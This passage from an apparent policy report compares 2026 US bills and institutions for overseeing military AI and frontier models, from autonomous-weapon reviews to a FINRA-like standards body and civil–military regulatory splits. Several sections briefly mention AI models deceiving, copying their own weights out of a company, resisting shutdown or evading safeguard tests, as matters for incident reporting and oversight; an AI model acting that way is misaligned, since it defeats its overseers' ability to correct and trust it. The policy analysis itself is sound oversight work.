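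The bill would require a senior official to approve the target-ranking software in Case B, closing a gap in the directive. In Case A, whether approval was needed would depend on what the staff asked. Summarising reports is not on the list, but an officer who asks the model which bridge to destroy may be using AI to support a lethal targeting decision. The Pentagon would have to get approval for that use or stop staff from asking such questions.

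The secretary would have to notify the armed services committees 15 days before deployment, or within 48 hours afterwards in extraordinary circumstances. The bill requires this notice only the first time a category of application is deployed, although the *Section-by-Section Analysis* (2026) from Senator Gillibrand's office suggests that it applies to every deployment. American forces already use AI to help identify targets, so the secretary could argue that this category has been deployed before and never notify the committees about the software in Case B.

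Companies that supply frontier models to the Pentagon would have to report security incidents and worrying model behaviour. They would have 72 hours to report stolen model weights, foreign infiltration attempts, a compromised supply chain, poisoned training data, or a model's attempt to copy its own weights out of the company. They would have seven days to report a serious vulnerability or previously undisclosed model behaviour such as deception. The secretary would then have seven days to notify the committees, so Congress might learn of a theft ten days after the company did. The drone maker in Case C would almost certainly have no duty to report, because its small model is not a frontier model.

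Gillibrand's bill would also forbid the Pentagon to develop, buy or use most autonomous weapons. The exceptions resemble the directive's exemptions from senior review, but leave out supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles. The secretary would have to certify each excepted weapon to Congress 30 days before fielding it. Semi-autonomous weapons, which the bill defines to include homing missiles that lock on after launch, would need the same certification, so the extra work could be considerable. Read literally, the bill also prohibits developing an excepted weapon until it has completed operational testing, which is presumably a drafting mistake, since a weapon can't be tested before it is developed.

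For any other autonomous weapon, including the drone in Case C, the secretary would have to petition Congress and explain why a semi-autonomous weapon could not do the job. The Pentagon could field the drone only if Congress enacted a joint resolution naming the weapon and its mission. The permission would expire after three years.

### Three other approaches

Senator Elissa Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (S. 4113) consists mainly of bans. Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (S. 4682) relies on testing. Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, or HALO Act (S. 4697), builds on the Pentagon's existing review.

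| Bill | Who approves | Outright bans | Notice to Congress | Waiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gillibrand | An under secretary or the vice chairman; Congress for most autonomous weapons | AI selecting nuclear targets or launching; most profiling of Americans at home; most autonomous weapons, unless Congress approves | 15 days before a category's first use, or 48 hours after; 30 days before fielding an excepted weapon | None, but notice can be late |
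| Slotkin | No new approver | AI launching a nuclear weapon; monitoring people in the US without an individual legal basis; lethal autonomous force without appropriate human judgement and supervision | Within 5 days after a waiver | The secretary personally, for autonomous weapons only; one year, renewable |
| Kelly | The director of operational test and evaluation, for unsupervised autonomous weapons | None | Reports and briefings every six months | None |
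| Schiff | Two under secretaries and the vice chairman, before development and again before fielding | Removing people from nuclear decisions; tracking people in the US without legal authority; inferring traits such as religion or race | Reports every six months, including to the intelligence and judiciary committees | None, but several exemptions |

To use the waiver in Slotkin's bill, the secretary would have to certify that the weapon goes against the commander's intent no more often than trained people doing the same job in the same conditions. Directive 3000.09 has no such measurable limit. But the Pentagon may have no record of how often soldiers make comparable errors, such as misidentifying lorries at dusk, and if they make them often, the standard would be easy to meet. The bill would also tie other uses of AI in autonomous weapons to the directive's January 2023 text, so a secretary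 could not loosen those rules by rewriting the directive.

Kelly's bill would give the decision to the head of the Pentagon's testing office, who is not responsible for delivering any weapons programme. A red team would first try to jam, spoof and manipulate the weapon, and the office would have to review new test results after any significant software update. The proposed two-thirds cut to the office's budget would make this hard to do. The standard is also weak, because the bill requires people to be able to supervise or stop a weapon only "when appropriate given system design". The maker of the drone in Case C could argue that its design makes supervision inappropriate once the link is lost.

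Schiff's bill would prohibit an uncrewed weapon that loses communications from selecting and attacking targets that an operator has not already selected. This might remove the main reason to buy the drone. However, the clause appears to let an operator select a "general class" of targets in advance, so an order to attack enemy lorries might be enough. The bill is also inconsistent about weapons already in use. One section would require the secretary to stop using non-compliant weapons immediately, while another calls for a justification for continuing to field them.

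None of these three bills would require senior approval of the target-ranking software in Case B. Slotkin's bill adds no approver, the certification in Kelly's bill covers only unsupervised weapons, and Schiff's bill exempts both semi-autonomous weapons and software that is not a weapon.

### The annual defence acts

The act for fiscal year 2026 had already required the Pentagon to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee, co-chaired by the deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The committee must write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing advanced AI, including artificial general intelligence, and report to Congress by 31 January 2027. It cannot approve or refuse a system. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, warn that it has no dedicated staff or budget and has to meet only once every three months. As of 30 June, they had found no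 public sign that the Pentagon had set it up by the 1 April deadline, although the law does not require an announcement.

The same act's framework for assessing AI models is due in June 2027, and the Pentagon must use it to assess its major AI systems by January 2028. A major system is one with at least 500 users a year. The planning assistant in Case A would probably qualify, but the software in Case B might not, because only a few dozen analysts may use it.

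For fiscal year 2027, the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed much stricter rules. It approved its draft (S. 4784) in June by 18 votes to 9, according to *SASC's $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (Breaking Defense, 2026). The Arms Control Association reports that the committee's Republican majority accepted text based largely on Democrats Chris Coons and Jack Reed's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, along with substantial parts of Kelly's bill.

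The draft would write the directive's review into law. It would require that operators can supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control, and that the weapon records how it selects targets. The testing office would have to ensure that systems pass realistic tests like those the directive already requires. A central repository would collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Combining these reports could reveal a fault that several units had each seen only once.

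The draft would also ban AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon but, unlike Gillibrand's bill, would not stop AI from choosing the targets. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) describes two more bans, on monitoring or targeting people in the United States and on using lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". The ban on lethal force would change little unless someone defined "appropriate".

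The Coons–Reed bill would also change the review it puts into law. The directive requires three officials to agree. Under the bill, the under secretary for research and engineering would verify a weapon alone, consulting the vice chairman before fielding. But verification would last only three years, while the directive sets no expiry date. During a conflict, the under secretary could also waive an updated legal review "for longer than one year", though the drafters may have meant "no longer than". Basumallik and colleagues point out that the committee's draft did not directly address the directive's own waiver, so it was unclear whether that waiver would still apply.

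The House draft left more to the Pentagon, which would have a year to update its own policy. The new policy would have to preserve commanders' responsibility for the use of force. It would also have to cover AI that recommends targets or helps plan operations, as Air & Space Forces Magazine reports in *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The policy would therefore cover Case B and some uses in Case A, but the Pentagon would decide how strict the rules were. Representative Valerie Foushee submitted to the House Rules Committee an amendment that would bar any advanced AI system the secretary found to be an unacceptable risk to human control, such as one able to resist shutdown. The amendment's outcome is unclear.

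On 14 July a Senate motion to begin debate on the committee's draft received a 50 to 46 majority but failed because it needed 60 votes (LegiScan, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). The House passed its version eight days later. In October the Center for American Progress urged Congress to include robust limits in the final act (*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*).

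The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the compromise text on 8 December, before either chamber had voted on it. It is unclear which provisions on autonomous weapons and military AI survived, and the committee's announcement does not mention them. The procurement and research titles of the compromise, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, include sections on autonomy in uncrewed ships, data security for AI systems and deputy directors for the testing office. No section heading in those two titles refers to a review of autonomous weapons. The review may still be elsewhere in the text, since the House Armed Services Committee had placed its own provision on autonomous systems in a later title, on cyberspace.

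### Who could refuse a weapon

A review written into law would be harder to avoid than the current one, because Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board could not waive it and no secretary could abolish it without Congress. Enforcement would still be difficult. The victims of an unlawful strike could seldom sue and might never learn that a required signature was missing, so in practice Congress would have to enforce the law.

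Under most of these proposals, the Pentagon would approve its own systems and Congress would only receive information. Notice alone can achieve little, as arms exports show. Presidents must normally notify Congress before large arms sales, and Congress can pass a joint resolution to block one. In 2019 both chambers voted to block sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but President Trump vetoed the resolutions and the sales went ahead. Committee leaders have still used notice to delay sales and negotiate changes. They would have less opportunity to do so in the 15 days that Gillibrand's bill allows, and under Slotkin's bill they would learn of a waiver only after the secretary had issued it.

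Two of the bills let someone outside the Pentagon refuse approval. Under Gillibrand's bill, the drone in Case C would stay out of service unless Congress voted for it. The bill limits Senate debate to ten hours to keep opponents from stalling the vote, but it has no similar procedure for the House, so House leaders might be able to block a weapon by never scheduling a vote.

The Coons–Reed bill would instead let the secretary exempt a weapon that nobody continuously monitors, unless a defence committee objected within 30 days. The secretary would first have to review the weapon and find it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives. This is consistent with a memo reported in Axios' *Dems introduce bill for "responsible" defense AI* (2026), which described human oversight and manual override as requirements until AI reached a reliability threshold. A court might strike down the committee's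 veto, because the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress cannot overrule an executive decision of this kind without passing a law through both chambers and presenting it to the president. It is unclear whether the Senate committee kept the clause in its draft.

The Pentagon could object that Congress is a poor judge of weapons. A company with factories in many states might win votes for a bad drone, and a public resolution naming the weapon would alert the enemy to it. The secrecy problem is manageable, because Gillibrand's bill puts the supporting details in a classified annex. Preventing votes for a bad drone is harder, because neither bill gives the committees their own testers. They would have to judge the drone largely on evidence from the department that wants to use it.

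## What kind of national body

An authority that approves AI models needs its own testers, and somebody has to appoint its heads, pay for it and correct its mistakes. The main American proposals of 2026 give these jobs to very different parties, from the president to the AI companies.

### The proposals compared

In September, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued for a five-member commission in *The AI Regulatory Commission* (Sunstein, 2026). He prefers this to a single head because a group deliberates more and brings in more points of view. The commission would investigate companies, require regular reports, write binding rules and impose fines. It could also issue emergency orders against imminent or catastrophic threats. Sunstein leaves open whether it should grant licences. Representative Ro Khanna has also called for an independent commission.

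An executive agency usually has one head, who answers to the president. The Environmental Protection Agency works this way, and so would the Department of Artificial Intelligence in the Sanders–Casar bill. One head can decide faster than a five-member commission, which matters in an emergency, but a president can reverse the agency's policy by appointing a new head.

Rasser wants Congress to create an agency with the narrower job of reviewing the security risks of frontier models. It would apply the same process to every developer whose models raised comparable concerns, from Anthropic to Meta. Later, it and its counterparts in allied countries might recognise each other's reviews.

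In July, Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, suggested an industry-funded self-regulatory organisation that would set and enforce rules for its members under a government agency's supervision. This is the proposal closest to the White House's plans. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, in which he sets it out, models the organisation on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers.

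The table gives the usual American arrangement for each kind of body, adjusted where a proposal departs from it. The last row covers the existing Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre.

| Body | Who appoints and removes its heads | Who pays | What it may order | Who reviews it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission | The president, with the Senate's consent to appointments | Congress, or companies under a legal duty | Rules, reports, fines and emergency measures; possibly licences | Courts |
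| Executive department | The same, but with one head | Congress | Whatever its statute allows, such as charters for developers | Courts |
| Self-regulatory organisation | Its own board, which includes independent experts | Mostly AI companies | Nothing at first; later it could keep a model off the US market | A federal agency, then courts |
| Security review agency | The president, with the Senate's consent to appointments | Congress | Graded remedies for security risks | Courts |
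| CAISI | The administration | Congress | Nothing; it tests by agreement | The Commerce Department |

### Independence after *Trump v. Slaughter*

The argument for making an AI authority independent is that its decisions could make or ruin some of the world's most valuable companies, and a president who can dismiss its members can press them to refuse a critic's model or approve a friend's. Before the June shutdown, Rasser recalls, the Pentagon's head of research, Emil Michael, had called Amodei "a liar" with "a god-complex" on social media. Even if the government's technical case was sound, an outsider could reasonably wonder whether animosity had contributed to the shutdown.

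On the other hand, voters can remove a president but not a commissioner. Elected leaders also normally handle war and relations with China, and decisions about frontier AI may affect both.

In the United States, the Supreme Court has largely ruled out an AI commission that is independent of the president. Congress used to protect commissioners by letting the president dismiss them only for cause, such as neglect of duty. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Court ruled six to three that this protection was unconstitutional for the Federal Trade Commission, overruling a 1935 precedent. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can probably now dismiss the members of dozens of similar commissions at will. The ruling would very likely apply to an AI commission too, because the Court counts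 writing rules for private parties, deciding cases against them and suing them as executive power. On the same day, the Court let the Federal Reserve's governors keep their protection because of the central bank's "distinct historical tradition", which a new agency could not claim.

Sunstein accepts that Congress probably cannot make the commission independent, and suggests that the president promise publicly to dismiss members only for cause. The promise would make it politically harder to dismiss members, but no court would enforce it, and the next president could ignore it.

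Voting rules might work better. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could require a minimum number of members to be present, or more than a simple majority to act. If no more than three of five commissioners could belong to the president's party, and every decision needed four votes, the president's party would need at least one vote from outside it. The president could still dismiss the other two commissioners, but the remaining three could not act until the Senate had confirmed a replacement. The law would have to specify four votes, because a rule requiring four-fifths of the sitting members would let those three act on their own.

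A commission without enough members to vote could not grant licences, so companies would press the president to fill the seats. If the law required only a waiting period instead of a licence, every model would go ahead once the period ended, because the commission could not vote to block it. Emergency orders would need a separate rule, perhaps letting the chair act alone for a few days.

After *Slaughter*, a commission differs less from an executive agency than it used to. It still has the advantage that dissenting members can publish their reasons. Other countries have more freedom to make a regulator independent. Britain's Parliament could protect the head of an AI regulator from dismissal by ordinary statute, and EU law already requires member states to keep their data protection authorities independent.

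### How FINRA works

FINRA is a private, non-profit organisation. Federal law requires nearly every brokerage that deals with the public to belong to it, so membership works much like a licence, and a firm that FINRA expels loses its business. FINRA writes rules, sends examiners into firms, tests individual brokers before they may sell securities, and fines or suspends offenders. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties. A firm that loses at the SEC can go to court.

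FINRA's critics think it is too lenient with the firms that fund it. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly made this complaint. Brad Bennett, once FINRA's head of enforcement, said that some large brokerages would rather pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than pay for compliance. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk firms as "restricted", but it labelled none in the first year. The consultancy SLCG thought at least 13 deserved the label. SLCG advises securities litigation firms, so it has some interest in finding bad brokers, but even an observer more sympathetic to FINRA might have expected it to label at least one firm.

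An AI body would be more vulnerable to its members than FINRA is. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms and can offend any one of them without much risk. A body for frontier developers might have six members. If membership was voluntary and they paid equal shares, any of them could leave, and the body would lose a sixth of its income.

FINRA's authority also comes from an act of Congress. No American law requires AI developers to join a standards body, and the SEC's job is to supervise securities markets. An executive order could set up a voluntary body under the SEC, but making membership compulsory would almost certainly require legislation.

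Other federal agencies besides the SEC have explicit statutory authority to delegate powers to such organisations, although Kahn describes the SEC as the only one. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, for example, supervises the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets standards for the power grid. This may be a better analogy for AI because the standards are technical and a failure can harm millions of people. The electricity industry founded the organisation in 1968, after a blackout in the north-east, and its standards were voluntary. Congress made them enforceable only in 2005, two years after another blackout cut off power to about 50 million people.

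A self-regulatory organisation would probably not get around *Slaughter*, even though the president does not appoint its board. American courts are wary of private bodies that use public power unsupervised. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage until the SEC had reviewed the decision. An AI body that could keep a model off the market would need similar supervision by an agency like the SEC, whose commissioners the president can probably now dismiss at will.

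### From voluntary tests to a condition of release

Hassabis would introduce the new system in stages:

1. The standards body chooses a set of benchmarks and treats any model that scores above certain thresholds as a frontier model. All other models are exempt.
2. Developers voluntarily share frontier models with the body up to 30 days before release. It tests them for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs of deception or attempts to get around safeguards.
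3. The body updates the tests, perhaps every quarter. At first it consults the developers about them, but later it writes its own and keeps them secret, so that nobody can train a model to pass.
4. Once the tests have proved effective, a frontier model has to pass them before release in the United States, whatever country it comes from.
5. If the situation is serious enough, the body coordinates a slowdown among the leading developers.

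The fourth stage would amount to authorising each model. A company would not need a licence to exist or to train models, and the body would have no authority over models used only internally. The developer in Case A would have to submit its model, but the drone maker in Case C would be exempt because its model is too small. Kahn adds that the scheme would not stop a country from building a powerful model solely for its armed forces, since such a model would never go on sale.

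Benchmarks would catch a powerful model trained with little compute, which a compute threshold would miss. The period of "up to 30 days" is less reassuring because it sets a maximum but no minimum. A developer could hand over the model the day before release and still say it had taken part.

The plan depends most on the move from the third stage to the fourth. Hassabis says that formal rules could "quickly follow" once the tests are effective and robust, but does not say who would decide that they are. Companies that dislike the tests could argue for years that the science isn't ready, and given how poor the tests are, they would often be right. Kahn reports that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio understood the pragmatic case for starting voluntarily but called for a clear roadmap to compulsory rules and for independent audits. The power grid's standards were voluntary for 37 years, which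 supports Bengio's view. A law could set in advance the date when the rules become compulsory and let Congress postpone it, so companies that wanted a delay would have to persuade Congress.

The last stage also raises a legal problem, because competitors who agree to slow down may be breaking antitrust law. Congress would probably have to exempt the agreement, or a government agency would have to supervise it closely.

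### Capture and money

Regulatory capture occurs when an authority comes to serve the companies it regulates. According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks, who still advises President Trump on technology, used the phrase to criticise the legislation that Amodei outlined in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Sacks presumably meant that the leading companies want rules that would burden their rivals.

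This charge has some basis, because a company about to catch up with the leaders would face the full cost of compliance just as it became a serious competitor. But the heaviest of Amodei's rules would fall on frontier developers, including Anthropic itself, and the government would enforce them. The charge applies at least as well to a body that the companies pay for and help to run. Yet Kahn reports that in July Sacks thought the FINRA-like proposal had merit and was better than direct government regulation.

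The most worrying precedent for industry funding is the credit-rating agencies. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid these agencies to rate the securities the banks were selling, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later collapsed. Three specialists writing for the Council on Foreign Relations see this as the closest analogy to AI companies funding their own evaluators. The analogy is inexact because a bank that disliked one agency's rating could try another, whereas AI developers would have only one standards body. Developers would therefore have less power over any single result, but more reason to influence who sat on the board.

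FINRA addresses this by having more public governors than industry representatives on its board. The specialists warn of "composition drift", in which the public members' interests change until the board no longer puts the public first. An AI expert who joins the board from a university, for example, may later want a job or a research grant from a developer.

Under this proposal, only neutral funders would pay for defining what "safe" and "tested" mean. AI companies would pay for shared testing equipment, and outside institutions with a record of public service would do the evaluations. This would prevent a company from buying an easier standard, but neutral funding is hard to guarantee because Congress can cut a budget and a foundation's donors may own shares in AI companies.

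A compulsory fee is a simpler safeguard. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its budget from fees that companies must pay by law, while Congress decides how much the agency may spend. Sunstein tentatively suggests that AI companies might be legally required to fund the AI commission in a similar way. The companies could still lobby Congress to cut the budget, but no company could threaten to stop paying after a bad result.

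Rasser replies to the whole objection by pointing to June 2026, when Amazon's findings led within a day to a worldwide shutdown of Fable 5, although no outsider was known to have validated them. If capture means that private claims decide public outcomes, it has already happened without an agency. This is a strong argument against leaving things as they are, but it does not show that a permanent agency would be harder to capture. An agency's mistakes could also last longer than the 18 days that Fable 5 was unavailable.

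### Existing regulators and AI institutes

A government could instead leave AI to its existing regulators. Drug regulators know what a dosing error can do to a patient, and aviation regulators know how cockpits work. Each would judge AI by the harm it might cause in its own field, and the government would not have to design a new institution.

This works reasonably well for finished products but badly for the models they are built on. If one frontier model is running in hospitals, banks and airports, three regulators might test it separately, or each might assume another had done so. None would be responsible for checking whether the model could help someone make a pathogen. The software in Case B and the drone in Case C also have no obvious civil regulator.

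AI institutes can fill part of this gap by testing a model once and sharing the results. Britain's AI Security Institute already tests frontier models before release, and CAISI does similar work in the United States, but neither can forbid a release. Under the EU's AI Act, by contrast, the European Commission can demand information about a general-purpose model, evaluate it, fine the developer and, if necessary, order the model off the market. It does so through its own AI Office, without setting up a separate commission or licensing developers.

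CAISI also shows how exposed to politics an institute inside a ministry can be. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. The administration had already replaced its first choice for the post because of past work for Anthropic, Kahn reports, and the centre appeared to have lost influence in a struggle between departments over AI policy. An institute that changes its head every few months will find it hard to build expertise or stand up to a company. Giving it a statute, a fixed budget and a right to see models might achieve more than replacing it with a new agency.

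### Staff, clearances and access

Most of the people who can test frontier models properly work for the companies that make them. Specialists at the Council on Foreign Relations propose paying for students' training in return for a period of public service, as American intelligence agencies do, and offering evaluators stable careers. They also want companies to lend engineers to build testing tools. But scholarships take years to produce an expert, and a borrowed engineer goes back to the developer knowing how the tests work.

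Rules on conflicts of interest further reduce the supply of evaluators. A rule that stops evaluators from judging a former employer's model for a year or two after leaving is sensible. But a ban on anyone who has ever worked for a frontier developer would exclude many of the best candidates, and officials could use it selectively against people from a company they disliked.

Some evaluators would also need security clearances because, unlike a FINRA examination, their tests might produce national security secrets, such as how a model breaks into a power station. The specialists propose three levels of disclosure: unclassified ratings for the public, confidential findings for the developer, and classified details of dangerous abilities. They want the body to establish these levels before evaluators first find a dangerous ability, because officials tend to classify more and more when there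 are no set limits.

Security clearances give a president another means of control. The executive branch grants them, and American courts rarely question a decision to withdraw one. A president could therefore shut the staff of even a private standards body out of its most important work. Congress could require written reasons for each withdrawal and an appeal to a panel outside the president's office, though the courts might object.

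Evaluators cannot do much without access to the model. At present, companies grant access at their discretion, for one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements. The specialists would tie access to funding in agreements lasting several years, covering models in internal use as well as those on sale. A company that then withheld a model would be in breach of contract, but the evaluators still would not have access. A statute could go further and forbid release until they had it. Doing much of the testing on the developers' own computers would be safer than collecting copies of the weights in one place, because of the risk of espionage.

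### Where the American plans stand

In July the White House was considering its own version of the FINRA idea, an AI regulator that would report to the SEC. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan, and the president's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was reviewing it, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). It was unclear what tests the body would require, who would pay for it and what the SEC would do. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported that Hassabis hoped to have a body working before the end of the year.

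By September the plan had stalled. Officials had drafted an executive order, but Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed new regulation, and the White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first. *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, a Chinese article by 李, relays this account from a report by The Information.

The three companies now plan to set up a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027, without government oversight. It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. Its enforcement powers remain undefined, Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. 李 reports that the working group had not decided whether the authority would test models itself or how it would share the work with CAISI, which some members thought had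 too few resources. The group expected to leave Meta and many open-source developers out of the first round. Without a government overseer like the SEC, the authority would have the same conflict of interest as FINRA but would lack FINRA's power to compel companies to comply.

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies signed a one-page accord on AI safety, which Trump called "morally binding". A task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, is to carry it out. According to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026), Clayton may allow the industry to establish a self-regulatory organisation under the accord. That might yet give the companies' authority some official standing.

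*White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period. That period ends on 12 February 2027. The task force must report on the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend what the federal government should be responsible for. According to 鲍, in *AI沙皇”人选定了！*, which relays *The Wall Street Journal*, it will also review existing law and possible legislation, but it intends to work with the companies rather than replace self-regulation.

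At its first meeting the task force commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that it did not discuss any new laws or rules. Its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late notice of incidents. Emil Michael, who insulted Amodei, is building the system for reporting incidents, and his department buys AI from several of the companies that will have to report. Later in October Clayton said that recommendations would come soon but declined to promise a date, according to 杨 in *美国人工智能事务主管：负责任开发AI的建议将很快发布*.

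## Dividing authority between a civil regulator and the defence ministry

A civil regulator that tests frontier models will often test software that armed forces also use. AI laws have mostly dealt with this overlap by excluding military use.

### What the exclusions say

Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2* reproduces, excludes AI systems sold, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion covers both public and private organisations, whether or not anyone has modified the system. The EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Recital 24*, an introductory note that helps courts interpret the law, justifies the exclusion on the grounds that the EU's founding treaty leaves national security to the member states and that international law is a better framework for regulating AI in war.

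The exclusion applies only "in so far" as the purpose is military, so the Act can cover a product in part. Under the recital, a company that sells a system for both civilian and military purposes must comply. *AI governance for defense across military, dual-use and civilian AI*, a guide from the compliance firm Modulos, gives the same interpretation. But if a ministry uses a civilian product for a military purpose, the Act doesn't cover that use. A military system comes under the Act if someone uses it for policing or disaster relief, even temporarily.

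The developer in Case A must therefore meet the Act's requirements for its model, because it also sells to civilians, but the EU's AI regulators have no authority over how planning staff use the model. The target-ranking software in Case B and the drone in Case C are outside the Act as long as only armed forces use them. If a police force bought the software to pick out suspects, the software's maker would have to comply with the Act, though Modulos notes that the duties for listed high-risk uses start only in December 2027.

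Read literally, the Act's duties for general-purpose models might still apply to a frontier model that a company makes only for armed forces. The military exclusion mentions only "AI systems", while a separate exclusion for scientific research mentions both systems and models.

Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* warns that national security is hard to distinguish from ordinary public security, and that other laws may limit the AI Act's exclusion. In 2020, the EU's Court of Justice held that EU privacy law still applied when governments made telecoms companies keep or hand over data for national security. A contractor exempt from the AI Act may still have to obey data protection law.

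The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI and human rights, which countries outside Europe can also join, has a simpler and broader exclusion. It puts "matters relating to national defence" outside its scope, whether or not a system is exclusively military. States also need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, but this exemption, unlike the one for defence, requires those activities to respect international law and democratic institutions.

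Neither text stops a country from regulating military AI itself.

### Five ways to share authority

The United States once gave a single body, the Atomic Energy Commission, responsibility for making nuclear weapons, promoting nuclear power and regulating its safety. Congress split it up in 1974. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over the licensing of civil reactors, and weapons work went to what is now the Department of Energy. The department does not need an NRC licence to run its weapons plants.

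The Commission does, however, regulate some facilities that supply the military. It licenses two private plants that make fuel for the Navy's reactors, but not the reactors on the ships. In 2002 it also allowed Watts Bar, a civil power station in Tennessee, to produce tritium for nuclear warheads. It judged whether the reactor would still be safe, and left others to decide whether the country needed the tritium.

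A government could divide authority over AI in at least five ways.

| Arrangement | Case A: planning assistant | Case B: target-ranking software | Case C: drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The regulator has no say over defence | It tests only the civilian version | The ministry decides alone | The ministry decides alone |
| The regulator licenses the company but not the use | It also tests any military version | It knows the original model but not the contractor's additions | It has no role unless arms suppliers need a licence |
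| A civil and a military authority must both approve | Workable for the model, but not for every use | Both test the same secret system | The civil approval adds little |
| An independent inspectorate advises the ministry | It can check what staff ask the model | It can check how officers treat the rankings | It can check the test evidence |
| A court or parliamentary committee approves | There are too many uses to approve | It can approve the procedure but not each target | It makes one decision about one weapon |

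A regulator with no say over defence may never see the version of a model that soldiers use. Anthropic made a separate version of its model Claude, Claude Gov, for national security customers. According to a 2026 ruling in the company's lawsuit against the Pentagon (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*), the commercial version has safeguards that can intervene when they detect harmful activity, while Claude Gov only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see. By September 2026 the Pentagon was also deploying other frontier models tuned for military work (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

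Licensing the company solves this problem, because the regulator can inspect everything the company trains, whoever the customer is. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses the makers of naval fuel in this way. But inspecting a developer reveals little about how its customers use the model. Anthropic could not view the Pentagon's prompts, so an inspector at its offices could not have found out whether an officer was using the model to shorten a memo or to choose a bridge to destroy.

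Suspending the licence would be difficult as well. 정 (2026) reports in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* that the Pentagon gave itself 180 days in March 2026 to remove Anthropic's products, but missed the deadline because Claude was built into so many systems. The law might have to let the minister keep using a suspended model after accepting the risk in writing.

Britain's nuclear weapons programme needs approval from two regulators. The Office for Nuclear Regulation licenses the sites where the state-owned company AWE makes warheads, and a regulator inside the defence ministry authorises the defence work there. The civil regulator protects workers and neighbours, and does not judge the warhead's design. This works because the two regulators assess different things. In Case A, the civil regulator could likewise assess whether the model could help someone make a pathogen, while the ministry assessed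 whether it was good enough for planning. In Cases B and C, both would mainly assess whether the system mistakes civilians for targets. Every update would then need two approvals based on the same question, and the law would have to determine whose decision prevails if they disagree.

An inspectorate that only advises avoids that deadlock. Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988 to oversee safety at the Department of Energy's weapons plants. Its five members can investigate and publish recommendations to the energy secretary, who must publicly accept or reject each one and give reasons for a rejection. If the Board finds an imminent or severe threat, it also informs the president. It cannot license or close a plant, but secretaries have accepted most of its recommendations, probably because rejecting a public safety warning is embarrassing.

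A similar body for military AI would be most useful in Case B. Its inspectors could sit with the officers and measure how long they spend on each recommendation and how often they reject one, which testing the software alone would not reveal. Such a body would suit Case C less well. The Board's mandate excludes the safety of nuclear weapons themselves, so it is a stronger precedent for inspecting where and how people work on weapons than for judging a weapon.

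Courts already approve some secret government activities. The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court hears requests to monitor suspected spies, usually with only the government present. Under a 2008 law, it has also carried out yearly reviews of the rules for one surveillance programme, without approving individual targets. A court could similarly review the procedure for using the software in Case B. But judges are poorly placed to decide whether a drone's error rate is acceptable, and American judges are reluctant to make such decisions.

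Parliamentary committees are less reluctant to review military decisions. Germany's defence ministry has long had to submit its larger purchases (in recent years, those above €25 million) to the budget committee of the Bundestag. In 2022 this gave members a vote on buying missiles for the air force's Heron drones. However, a price threshold would miss a cheap drone, so a committee for military AI would need one based on what the weapon does.

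A company licence and an inspectorate together are probably the best arrangement for Cases A and B. A minister's power to ignore the inspectors' advice matters much more in Case C, because nobody can correct the drone after launch. That is a good reason to keep committee votes for autonomous weapons.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over the use of Claude was about a contract, and no regulator or inspectorate was involved.

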